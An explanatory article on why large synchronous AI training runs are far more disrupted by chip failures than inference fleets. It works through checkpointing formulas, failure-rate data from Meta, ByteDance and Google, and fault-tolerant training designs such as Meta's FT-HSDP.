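# Why training clusters are more fragile than inference fleets when hardware fails

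## How do training and inference use chips differently?

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights by running the model on a very large body of text and other data and adjusting them slightly after every batch. Inference is running the trained model, with its weights fixed, to do tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Both run on processors built for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs (chips, for short), which are often grouped eight to a server, or node.

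Chip failures disrupt training much more than inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips in lockstep, so one fault can halt all of them. A company that serves a model to users runs many separate copies, and one fault usually stops only one copy. Engineers care about this difference because idle chips are expensive. It also matters for AI governance, since whether a project cut off from new chips could keep running its models long after it lost the ability to train new ones depends largely on how the chips share the work.

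### One training step

Most large training systems are synchronous, meaning every chip must finish a step before any chip can begin the next. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes this cycle in a system that Meta built for very large clusters.

At the start of a training step, each group of chips takes its own batch of data. The chips run the model on the batch, compare its predictions with the actual text, and then work backward through the model to compute a gradient. The gradient contains a number for each weight, showing how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight increased. The groups then exchange gradients and add them up, so they all have the same totals. An optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes, updates the weights, and the next step starts with the new weights. At Meta, a step takes about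 20 seconds on average.

The chips exchange gradients around a ring. Each chip divides its gradients into one portion for each member of the ring and passes a portion to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. With N chips, each one holds the finished total for a single portion after N − 1 rounds, and another N − 1 rounds carry the finished portions to every chip. By the usual formula, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, each chip sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data, or nearly twice the size of the gradients in a long ring. If one chip stops passing portions on, no chip gets a complete total.

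The update also leaves something behind. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The optimizer then moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v, apart from small corrections. The constants β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1, so m and v depend on every earlier step, with older steps counting less, and can't be recovered from the weights alone. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a stopped run resumes, therefore has to include this optimizer state as well as the weights. Meta's checkpoints contain both, along with the position reached in the training data. The chips write the weights and optimizer state to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour at 20 seconds a step.

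### Dividing the work

Training needs many chips for both memory and speed, but for frontier models, speed usually requires far more chips than memory does. Llama 405B, for example, is a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Nvidia, 2026) estimates that training it takes about 12,900 gigabytes of memory, which would fill about 161 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Meta used about 16,000 chips because training on 161 would have taken years.

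Engineers divide the work in four main ways, and large runs combine several of them:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the data, and the copies combine their gradients once per step.
- Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer, so that each chip holds some of the layers and hands its results to the chip that holds the next ones.
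- Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer, so that several chips each compute part of the layer and then merge the parts.
- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and each piece of text passes through only a few; different chips hold different experts and send the text back and forth.

Some ways of splitting training across chips couple them much more tightly than others. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) explains that tensor parallelism moves data between chips in every layer for every small batch, and is fast only over the very fast links inside a server or rack. Plain data parallelism needs just one exchange per step. In a popular variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the weights and collects the rest from its peers shortly before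 use. Fan and colleagues at Nvidia ran a model with two trillion parameters across 12,288 chips using a scheme that combines the sharded and tensor approaches.

In Meta's network, the delay between chips in different buildings is about 30 times the delay within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each full copy of the model, which spans thousands of chips, inside one building or part of one. A training run has 10 to 20 such copies, and only the gradients they exchange once per step cross between buildings.

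### One inference request

A replica is a copy of a model in service. It runs on one or more chips that together hold the full weights and can answer requests on their own. Gateway software sits between users and a pool of replicas. It decides whether to admit each request, then picks a replica to handle it. It may pick one that is lightly loaded or, as *Lodestar* (2026) describes, one that has already processed the same opening text.

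*Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases in how a replica answers a request. In the first, prefill, the replica reads the whole prompt in parallel. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. Replicas serve many people at once by batching requests, so a single pass yields one token for every request in the batch that has reached decode.

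The replica stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a KV (key-value) cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. The cache grows with the conversation, and the memory left over for it limits how many requests a replica can handle together. Its size depends heavily on the model's design. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the part of the cache that grows with the conversation takes 890 bytes per token in that model, so a million tokens need less than a gigabyte. The company's first model used 437 times as much per token, so a million tokens would need nearly 400 gigabytes.

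The KV cache, unlike the state of a training run, is disposable. When a replica runs out of memory, it evicts some requests' caches and later recomputes or reloads them. DeepSeek also stores caches on disk to avoid repeating the prefill for requests that share an opening, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If a replica fails mid-conversation, the cache in its chips' memory is lost, but as long as the conversation's text survives somewhere, another replica can rebuild the cache from it. The user waits longer or has to resend the request.

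The replicas in a training run must add up their gradients every step, while those in an inference fleet don't need to exchange results and share little more than a gateway. Inference chips do sometimes depend on one another. Some operators run prefill and decode on different pools of chips, so a single request depends on both pools. The largest mixture-of-experts models also run on replicas of dozens of chips, and *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) stresses that these chips depend on one another for every token. Even so, the contrast holds up in practice. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), serving work moves from a failed node to healthy ones, but a trainer failure requires restarting the whole job.

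### What each must hold in memory

The usual figure for training with Adam is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training. Two bytes hold the working copy of the weight, two hold its gradient, four hold a precise "master" copy that the optimizer updates, and eight hold Adam's two averages. Nvidia calculates 18 bytes for Llama 405B because it assumes gradients of four bytes instead of two. Neither total includes the activations, which are intermediate results that the chips keep from the forward pass for the backward pass. Activations added about 5,600 gigabytes in the Llama example.

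Inference needs the weights and the KV cache, and the weights can be stored at lower precision than in training. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) lists the stored sizes of dozens of models. Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter model, takes 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 236 at 8 bits, or about two bytes and one byte per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stores most of its weights in 4 bits, takes about 0.56 bytes per parameter. Across the models tested in the paper, the makers' own 8-bit versions showed no measurable change in overall score.

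| Bytes per parameter | Training, standard Adam | Training, compressed | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 (working and master copies) | 3 | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 | none |
| Optimizer averages | 8 | 2 | none |
| Total | 16 | 7 | about 0.5 to 2 |

The compressed column comes from *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which stored the master weights and Adam's averages in fewer bits and found no measurable loss of quality. The tests included fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters, which is far from a frontier training run. The result therefore shows that the 16 bytes can be reduced, but not that a leading lab could halve them now.

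By standard figures, training needs at least eight times as much memory per parameter as inference, before counting activations. For inference at 8 bits, Llama 405B takes 405 gigabytes and fits on one node of eight 80-gigabyte chips, with room left for the KV cache. The weights, gradients and optimizer state for training it would fill more than eleven such nodes.

The size of what a chip holds in memory matters less for surviving failures than whether it changes. Inference never changes the weights, so a replica that loses its memory can reload them from any stored copy and be exactly where it was. Training replaces its weights and optimizer averages at every step, so a checkpoint starts going out of date as soon as the chips write it. If the run has to go back to that checkpoint, the chips must redo all the work they did since. Checkpoints are also large. A standard Adam checkpoint takes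 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 terabytes for a model with two trillion parameters.

### Interruption and attrition

A hardware "failure" can mean either an interruption or attrition. An interruption stops a job until the operator reboots the machine and reloads the saved state, and the job then continues with as many working chips as before. Attrition is the permanent loss of a chip or part that nobody replaces.

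Many interruptions do no lasting damage. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery from training failures, describes how a contained memory error can kill the program on a chip but leave the chip fit to run a new one, and how a brief network outage can leave a job hanging after the connection returns. It is unclear how common such cases are, and the figures the paper cites vary widely. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. In a study of 256 chips, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The other failures don't necessarily mean dead chips either, since a reset or a repair can also bring hardware back.

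Operators also pull nodes out of service for running slowly, or as a precaution. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cautions that the number of excluded nodes therefore doesn't match the number of defective ones. A log of stopped jobs is not enough to tell how fast a stock of chips wears out.

When chips are in normal supply, the distinction has little effect on daily work. *Cluster repairs for GPU errors*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the service responds when a training job fails on a chip. It reboots the machine if a reboot or reset can fix the error, and replaces the machine if the chip needs replacing. The team that trained K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, did something similar by hand. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the team used 60 nodes and kept four more in reserve. After a hardware failure, it swapped in a reserve node and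 relaunched from the latest checkpoint.

An isolated project, one that keeps its installed hardware and power but gets no new chips or spare parts, can follow the same routines only while its reserves last. A training run can lose so much time to interruptions that it makes little progress even with plenty of chips left. Attrition reduces the number of usable chips until some jobs no longer fit. The project has to plan for both, and some faults that would have been interruptions become permanent losses once supply stops. For example, a node with a burnt-out power unit might be down for an afternoon if there is a spare. Without one, the node's eight working chips go out of use for good, unless a technician can take the part from another dead machine.

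## Why does one failed chip stop a whole training run, and what does that cost?

When one chip drops out of a synchronous run, the others finish their own share of the step and then stall at the gradient exchange. They can't continue without the missing chip because standard communication software fixes the list of participants when a job starts, and the lost chip usually held a slice of the weights and optimizer state that other chips need. So the operator stops the whole job and restarts it from the last checkpoint. Meta warns that the failure of any component, not just a chip, can halt synchronous training, and lists network switches among the common causes.

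A ten-minute stop on 100,000 chips wastes about 16,700 chip-hours, or nearly two years of work for a single chip. The total chip time lost depends on how long stops last and how often they happen, and both increase as runs grow.

### From the fault to the next useful step

Faults that produce an error message are fairly quick to deal with. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of incidents across 778,135 training jobs. ByteDance's systems detected clear errors in about a minute and took 2 to 15 minutes to locate the faulty machine. But more than 10% of incidents gave no clear signal. Most of these were hangs, in which the job stops making progress. A system that relies on logs can't detect a hang until the communication software times out, which takes 30 or 60 minutes. One hang took ByteDance's engineers more than an hour and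 a half to diagnose by hand.

The source of a failure is hard to find because a fault in one place causes symptoms everywhere. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, point out that the chip reporting a timeout may be working properly. It may have been waiting for another chip that never started the exchange, perhaps because that chip was stuck loading data. Some faults inside a server are even harder to trace. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family that includes Llama 405B, a broken link between two chips often shows up only as a memory operation that never finishes, with no error code.

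Meta traces the chain of waiting back to its origin. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects records from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds, showing which exchanges the chip has joined and which it has finished. If the job hangs, the tool follows the blocked exchanges back to one that no other exchange is blocking, then does the same for the chips within it. The analysis takes under five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 chips. When Meta injected about 1,500 faults into jobs running on hundreds of chips, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a real job on 8,000 chips that kept restarting for no obvious reason, which a similar tool traced to one network card.

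When quick tests don't identify the faulty machine, ByteDance's system evicts a whole group of suspect machines, because idling a few healthy ones wastes much less computing time than keeping thousands waiting for an exact diagnosis.

Next, the job needs a replacement. In Meta's simplest procedure, the job returns all its chips to the company's internal cloud and requests a new allocation, which can take up to five minutes. Keeping a few spare servers on standby cuts most of that delay. ByteDance also checks its standby machines beforehand so that a restart doesn't bring in another faulty one.

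All the chips must then set up their connections again, including the ones that never failed. In Meta's measurements this took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. That is six times as many chips but roughly twelve times as long. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* gives several reasons why setup time grows faster than the cluster:

- In the standard software, each chip has to contact a central coordinator in turn. With 100,000 chips, the last one waits 100 seconds just to connect.
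- The calculation that maps the network takes time proportional to the square of the number of chips. It took 10 seconds with 48,000.
- Beyond about 64,000 chips, connection requests overflow the coordinator's queue, and some of them silently fail.

The standard software needed more than four minutes for this at 96,000 chips. Meta's modified version creates the main communication group up to 11 times faster, but the 200 seconds for starting all the connections already includes Meta's improvements. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reports that setup initially took 1,047 seconds on just 2,048 chips. Chips spent much of that time waiting for all the others after each small group was formed. Removing most of these waits and other delays cut setup to under 5 seconds on 2,048 chips and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

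The job must also start its software, run health checks and load the checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found that the time these steps take doesn't grow much with scale. A slow storage system can still delay them. On the 504-chip cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, loading after a restart used on average only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed, and requests queued on the way.

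The job is still slow when it first restarts. At Meta, the first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the chips have to compile code and fill their queues of training data.

Finally, the run must redo everything since the last checkpoint. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, as at Meta, each failure means repeating about 17 minutes of training, which is longer than all the other stages of a well-run restart combined. It is also the easiest part to shrink. ByteDance keeps backup copies of the training state on other machines, arranged so that one failure is unlikely to destroy both the original and the backup. This lets it save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

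At 98,000 chips, Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart, not counting repeated work. Keeping restarts that short took a lot of engineering, and much smaller clusters can have longer outages. On the 504-chip cluster, automatic retries came a median of 11 minutes apart, but only 4 of 12 series of retries ended with the job running properly, after 73 attempts in total. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery.

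A chip that runs slowly without failing also delays the run, because every other chip waits for it at every step. *From Detection to Recovery* cites research on clusters of more than 10,000 chips in which 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 chips had slow chips. Those jobs finished about 35% late on average.

### Why bigger runs fail more often

Suppose that each chip, together with its share of the servers and network, causes failures at a constant rate λ, and that failures are independent of one another. The probability that one chip gets through a time t without a failure is e^(−λt). A synchronous job keeps going only if all N of its chips do, and the probability of that is

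(e^(−λt))^N = e^(−Nλt).

This is the same curve as for a single chip, but with a failure rate of Nλ. The mean time to failure of the job is therefore

M = 1/(Nλ),

so a job on twice as many chips runs for half as long before something stops it.

The best-known data come from training Llama 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours, plus 47 planned ones, mostly for maintenance. That is about one unplanned interruption for every 50,000 hours of a chip's running time. A desktop computer chip that caused an interruption once in nearly six years would seem very reliable, but a training job using 100,000 chips with that rate would stop every half hour.

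Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. About 78% of the interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Faulty GPUs and their main memory caused 220 of them, a rate of about 9 interruptions per 100 chips per year, though an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has died.

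Kokolis and colleagues tested the 1/N rule more directly. They analysed 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters, totalling about 24,000 chips, which ran 4 million jobs on anywhere from one chip to more than 4,000. In the larger cluster, hardware failures hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs made up 18.7% of the running time because big jobs fail much more often. They calculated a rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 nodes per day from all the jobs on more than 128 chips. They used the 1/N rule to project a mean time to failure of 1.8 hours at 16,384 chips and 0.23 hours (about 14 minutes) at 131,072. They report that the rule matched the observations well for jobs on more than 32 chips.

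One of their most prominent numbers, an observed mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips, doesn't fit the rule. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, a job that size, which uses 128 nodes, should fail every 29 hours. The 7.9-hour figure is close to what the rule gives for a job four times as large (7.2 hours at 4,096 chips). Scaling from 7.9 hours would give half an hour at 16,384 chips instead of 1.8 hours.

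The most likely explanation is that some failures weren't independent. During the study, one job on 1,024 chips crashed and automatically went back into the queue 35 times, which would add 35 failures to the count for that job size even if they all had the same cause. Kokolis and colleagues also say that experimental use caused related failures among smaller jobs, and their figure for 8-chip jobs is lower than the rule predicts (48 days instead of 154). Other related failures probably contributed to the 1,024-chip figure too. The 35 crashes alone could lower the average time to failure from 29 hours to 7.9 only if all the 1,024-chip jobs together ran for about 16 days, which seems very little for 11 months on a busy cluster.

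Failures are also spread unevenly across machines. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" nodes that repeatedly broke jobs while passing routine health checks. In the larger cluster, they made up 1.2% of the machines but affected 13% of daily jobs. Removing them reduced the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. In *From Detection to Recovery*, 3 of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a node. So the 1/N rule is a good guide to how failures grow with size within a cluster, but λ depends on the hardware, the workload and how strictly the operator removes bad machines. At 16,384 chips, the research cluster's rate predicts a failure every 1.8 hours, while the Llama 405B training run averaged one every 3.1 hours.

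### Meta's results at 32,000 and 100,000 chips

Synchronous training still works well at 32,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring Meta job of about that size spent 95–97% of its time on effective training, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. ByteDance reached 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

With eight chips per server, Meta's 32,000-chip job would have had an interruption roughly every 2.6 hours. Losing 3–5% of that time means losing about 5 to 8 minutes per interruption. This is plausible for a restart, but it leaves almost no time for repeated work. Either the job saved its state much more often than every half hour, or Meta's measure of effective time doesn't count all the repeated work as lost.

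The causes of interruptions had changed a good deal since Llama 405B:

| Cause | Llama 405B, 16,384 chips | Later job, about 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe devices (attached to the server's internal bus) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | not listed | 77 (11%) |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Faulty GPU (computation) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
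| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Other | 62 (15%) | 20 (3%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

The percentages for Llama 405B are calculated from the counts because Meta's table gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its count of 148 out of 419.

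Faulty GPU computation fell from first place to fourth, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixing specific faults and aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips. Meanwhile, new problems appeared, such as a firmware bug that prevented some drives from writing data. The operating-system faults were mostly temporary, and rebooting the server fixed them. Many of these stops therefore delayed the run without Meta losing any hardware.

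At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, which they call unacceptable. They use this figure to argue for a redesigned method that restarts only the part of the run containing the failure.

The 10 minutes comes from experiments at close to full scale, though Meta couldn't repeat them enough times to average out the noise. The 18 minutes is more doubtful. Salpekar and colleagues describe it in one place as an estimate from their studies and in another as a figure from production data. It implies 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate they measured at 32,000 chips. But that is almost identical to the 6.5 in the larger research cluster from 2024, and may come from that cluster.

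Meta's calculation is 1 − R/M, where R is the recovery time and M is the mean time to failure. The table below shows the results of the same calculation with the failure rates from the two long training runs.

| Failure rate taken from | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures at 100,000 chips | Effective time, 1 − R/M | Effective time, random failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 100,000-chip estimate | 6.4 | 18 minutes | 44% | 57% |
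| Llama 405B | 3.8 | 30 minutes | 67% | 72% |
| 32,000-chip job | 2.3 | 50 minutes | 80% | 82% |

Meta's formula subtracts a full 10 minutes for every failure, even one that occurs while the job is still recovering from the previous failure. The last column corrects for this. It assumes that failures arrive at random and that each one restarts the recovery, so a gap between failures yields useful time only when it is longer than R. The effective share is then e^(−R/M). The correction makes the most difference when failures are very frequent.

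So 44% looks pessimistic. At the failure rates Meta reported for its long runs, a synchronous job on 100,000 chips would be effective about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time. Even at 80%, the waste is equivalent to leaving 20,000 chips switched off. Runs spread over several buildings may fail more often per chip because they depend on more network equipment, but a threefold increase would need further explanation.

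These percentages also leave out repeated work, so the true figures would be lower. How much lower depends on how often the run saves its state.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means losing more work when a failure comes. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, an analysis by a research group that studies trends in AI, derives the best compromise. Let c be the time training stops for each save, t the time between saves, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate per chip. The fraction of time lost is then

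L(t) = c/t + gλt/2.

The c/t term is the cost of saving. The other term is the cost of repeated work: failures arrive at a rate of gλ, and each one destroys t/2 of training on average. To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero:

−c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/gλ).

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2cgλ). Epoch AI notes that the computer scientist John Young published the same formula in 1974.

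For example, a checkpoint of Llama 405B takes 4,860 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter. Meta's storage could write 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a save takes 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 chips and one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the mean time to failure is about 11,000 seconds. The best interval between saves is therefore √(2 × 2.43 × 11,000), or about 231 seconds. A run that saves this often would lose 2.1% of its time to saving and repeated work.

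If c stays the same, the share of time lost grows with the square root of the number of chips, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the loss. At 100,000 chips, the best interval between saves for Llama 405B would be about 94 seconds, and the run would lose around 5% of its time.

Larger models have larger checkpoints, though. At the same storage speed, saving the 24 terabytes of a two-trillion-parameter model would take 12 seconds. If training paused during each save and a failure occurred every 18 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints would be about 2.7 minutes, and about 15% of training time would be lost. Many systems now let the chips continue training during a save, so the practical loss can be much smaller.

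At this scale, a run that saved only every 33 minutes would take almost three times as long as it would without failures, even if every restart were instant, because most attempts would fail before saving anything. The formula above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that failures are rare compared with saves. In an appendix, Epoch AI derives a version without that assumption, in which repeated work multiplies the training time by (e^(t/M) − 1)/(t/M). With 33 minutes between saves (t) and 18 minutes between failures (M), the multiplier is 2.9.

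### Why Epoch AI and Meta reach different conclusions

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs in practice, although Meta found synchronous training unacceptable at 100,000 chips. Epoch AI defines the limit as the number of chips at which failures would come as fast as the system could save. For Llama 405B, with each chip failing on average once every 50,000 hours and each save taking 2.5 seconds, the limit is about 70 million chips. If each chip instead copied its state to the memory of four others, a save would take 0.32 seconds, and the limit would rise to about 560 million. If model size grows with the cluster and checkpoints spread efficiently over the network, the limit rises to at least tens of billions.

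The main reason is restart time. Epoch AI mentions recovery as one of the three costs of a failure, along with saving and repeated work, but its formula has no term for it. Adding a restart time r gives

L(t) = c/t + gλ(t/2 + r).

The new term, gλr, doesn't depend on the checkpoint interval t, so the best interval stays the same and changing it can't reduce the term. The term grows in proportion to the number of chips, while the loss from saving and repeated work grows only with the square root of that number.

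With Epoch AI's failure rate and Meta's 10-minute restart, a run on 100,000 chips would lose about 33% of its time to restarts, compared with the 5% lost to saving and repeated work in the Llama example. The formula with r included stops working at 300,000 chips rather than 70 million, because at that size failures come as fast as restarts finish. The limit would be lower if restarts took more than 10 minutes on larger clusters, and in Meta's measurements the time to set up connections grew faster than the cluster did.

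Restarts matter at smaller scales too. In a note, Epoch AI estimates that recovery took about five minutes for Llama 405B, because 128 copies of the model had to read their state from the same storage. With a failure every three hours, that adds nearly 3 percentage points to the 2.1% loss in its main calculation. The total is still well below the 10% upper limit on losses implied by Meta's report.

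Kokolis and colleagues had already included restart time in their formula for effective time, which for long, high-priority jobs is about 1 − (t/2 + r)/M. They estimate that a single job using their whole 16,000-chip cluster, with a five-minute restart, would be effective 70% of the time with hourly saves and 93% with saves every five minutes. Saving more often would fix most of the problem at that size, but at 100,000 chips restarts would have to be faster too. To reach 90% there, they calculate that a job would need to save about every two minutes and restart in about two minutes. This assumes the failure rate of their more reliable cluster, 2.34 per 1,000 node-days, which is almost exactly that of the later 32,000-chip job.

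Epoch AI proposes solving part of the restart problem by keeping spare nodes ready and letting them load their state from other chips' memory. It calculates that a cluster of a million chips would lose about 20 nodes an hour, so if replacing a node took a day, 480 spares would be enough, less than half a percent of the cluster. But a ready spare only removes the wait for a machine. The job still has to detect the fault, find its source, reconnect all the other chips and get through a slow first step. The calculation also assumes that someone keeps replacing the spares as they are used.

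Epoch AI is probably right that checkpointing itself won't limit training, and ByteDance's ability to save at every step supports this. The title of its analysis makes the broader claim that failures in general won't limit training. For synchronous training, that would require restart times to fall roughly as fast as clusters grow, or the failure rate per chip to fall instead. Meta's restarts got slower between 16,000 and 98,000 chips, despite what it calls heavy effort.

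## How far can training be redesigned to survive failures?

A failure costs a run two kinds of idle time: the pause while everything stops, and the wait for the faulty part to return once the rest has resumed. Suppose a run consists of G equal groups of chips. A failure stops all of them for a time S, and the group with the fault needs a time R to get back to work. In minutes of the whole cluster's time, the failure costs

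C = S + (R − S)/G,

and the run is effective for about 1 − C/M of the time, where M is again the mean time to failure. In an ordinary synchronous run nothing resumes until everything is ready, so S equals R and each failure costs the full restart time. Engineers can shorten the restart, or they can rebuild the run so that S is much smaller than R.

### Standby machines and faster diagnosis

ByteDance shortens the restart and leaves the lockstep alone. Wan and colleagues explain how the company decides how many spare machines to keep ready. It estimates from past records the chance p that a machine fails on a given day. It treats failures as independent, so the probability that exactly k out of n machines fail together is

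P(k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

ByteDance then keeps enough spare machines to cover 99% of cases. A job on 128 machines needs two spares and a job on 1,024 needs four, so the idle share falls from 1.6% to 0.4% as the job grows.

Each spare machine installs its software, tests itself and stays in a low-power mode until a job needs it. On 16,384 chips, using these spares restarted jobs up to 10.87 times faster than requeuing them. If more machines fail than there are spares, the job waits only for the additional machines it needs. ByteDance also holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure, so that a single restart both recovers the job and applies the changes.

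Using a spare machine requires first identifying the faulty one. ByteDance's system checks for operating-system faults every 2 seconds, chip faults every 10 and network faults every 30, instead of waiting for a communication timeout. When a job hangs, the system groups machines by the function calls they are executing. In a healthy synchronous job, nearly all machines are at the same point in the program, so it treats the small groups as suspects. It then looks for a unit that the suspects share, such as one pipeline, and evicts the whole unit. On a 9,600-chip job, that can mean removing eight machines to get rid of one or two bad ones. In two production jobs of that size, the method resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns without an engineer's help.

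Google keeps spares in larger blocks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes pods of thousands of TPUs built from "cubes" of 64 chips. Optical switches with tiny moving mirrors connect the cubes, so a job can run on any healthy cubes in the pod. In early generations, a job needed a physically contiguous block of idle chips. A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 cubes, leaving 16, or 11% of the pod, as spares.

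When part of a Gemini training run failed, Google restored its state from an intact copy of the model in other chips' memory instead of reloading it from storage. *Gemini* (2023), the paper on the first Gemini models, reports that this raised goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 85% to 97% in the largest job.

Standby machines cost little and work well at around 10,000 chips, as long as someone refills the pool. But every failure still stops the whole job, which is the main problem at 100,000 chips.

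### Continuing with fewer chips

By *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google no longer waited for replacement hardware before resuming training. It trained the models synchronously on several 8,960-chip pods across more than one datacenter. When hardware fails, the system drops the affected "slice" of chips, reorganises the rest and continues with a smaller batch of data. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines would take 10 minutes or more. While the slice recovers, the run keeps about 97% of its normal speed.

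The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Reorganisation took 3.3%, or two minutes in every hour. At 30 to 40 seconds per pause, that would be three or four interruptions an hour, which fits Google's statement that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. If each interruption had lasted 10 minutes, the same failures would have halted the run for 30 to 40 minutes of every hour.

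The other 3.3% was spent on rare cases where the elastic mechanism failed. So by then, Google had as much to gain from making recovery more reliable as from making it faster.

Elasticity needs no idle spares, but the whole cluster must pause once to drop a slice and again to take it back, however small the fault. When the slice returns, all the other chips wait while it receives the current weights and both of the optimizer's averages, about three times as many numbers as the model has weights.

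### Restarting only the failed copy

Google published few details of how its system reorganises itself. Meta's design, FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism), follows a similar principle, and Salpekar and colleagues describe it step by step.

Each replica is a full copy of the model, split across many chips. A chip exchanges gradients only with the chips that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas. Together these chips form a ring, so in a run with 12 replicas, each ring has 12 members. Only these rings connect the replicas, so only they have to handle members leaving and joining. Inside each replica, Meta still uses the standard communication software, which has a fixed list of participants.

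The standard software for exchanging gradients between GPUs runs almost entirely on the GPUs themselves, which are good at moving and adding numbers but bad at complicated decisions. In Meta's fault-tolerant exchange, the server's ordinary processor (CPU) controls which chips are in the ring, opens and closes connections, and limits how much data is in transit, while the GPU still transfers and adds the gradients. The CPU also sorts errors by type. If a neighbouring chip stops responding, the system drops it and tries again with the remaining chips. If a chip's own network card is broken, the program on that chip shuts down. In tests on rings of 2 to 16 chips, the exchange was at most 7% slower than Nvidia's standard library, and sometimes faster.

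A failure in the middle of an exchange can leave some chips with complete totals and others without. To handle this, the lead chip in each replica checks whether every other chip in that replica finished its exchange. If they all did, the replica updates its weights and moves on. If any did not, the replica discards its gradients and retries the step. Because each replica does this separately, some may end up a step behind, and they catch up in the same way as a replica that has restarted.

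For example, suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. The returning replica copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99 while the others compute their gradients. When the exchange comes, it contributes zeros:

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0.

The zeros leave the total unchanged, but the returning replica still receives G like the others. It has the same state and gradient as they do, so its optimizer computes the same new weights, and it trains step 101 normally. Without this trick, the others would already be on step 101 by the time it finished copying the state from step 99.

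Returning chips have to copy the state from healthy chips within roughly one step (20 seconds), or the healthy chips must wait. To speed this up, the healthy chips write their state to CPU memory, and the returning chips fetch it from many of them at once, over a different network from the one that carries gradients. The healthy chips don't have to freeze their state for copying, because the weights don't change until the end of the step.

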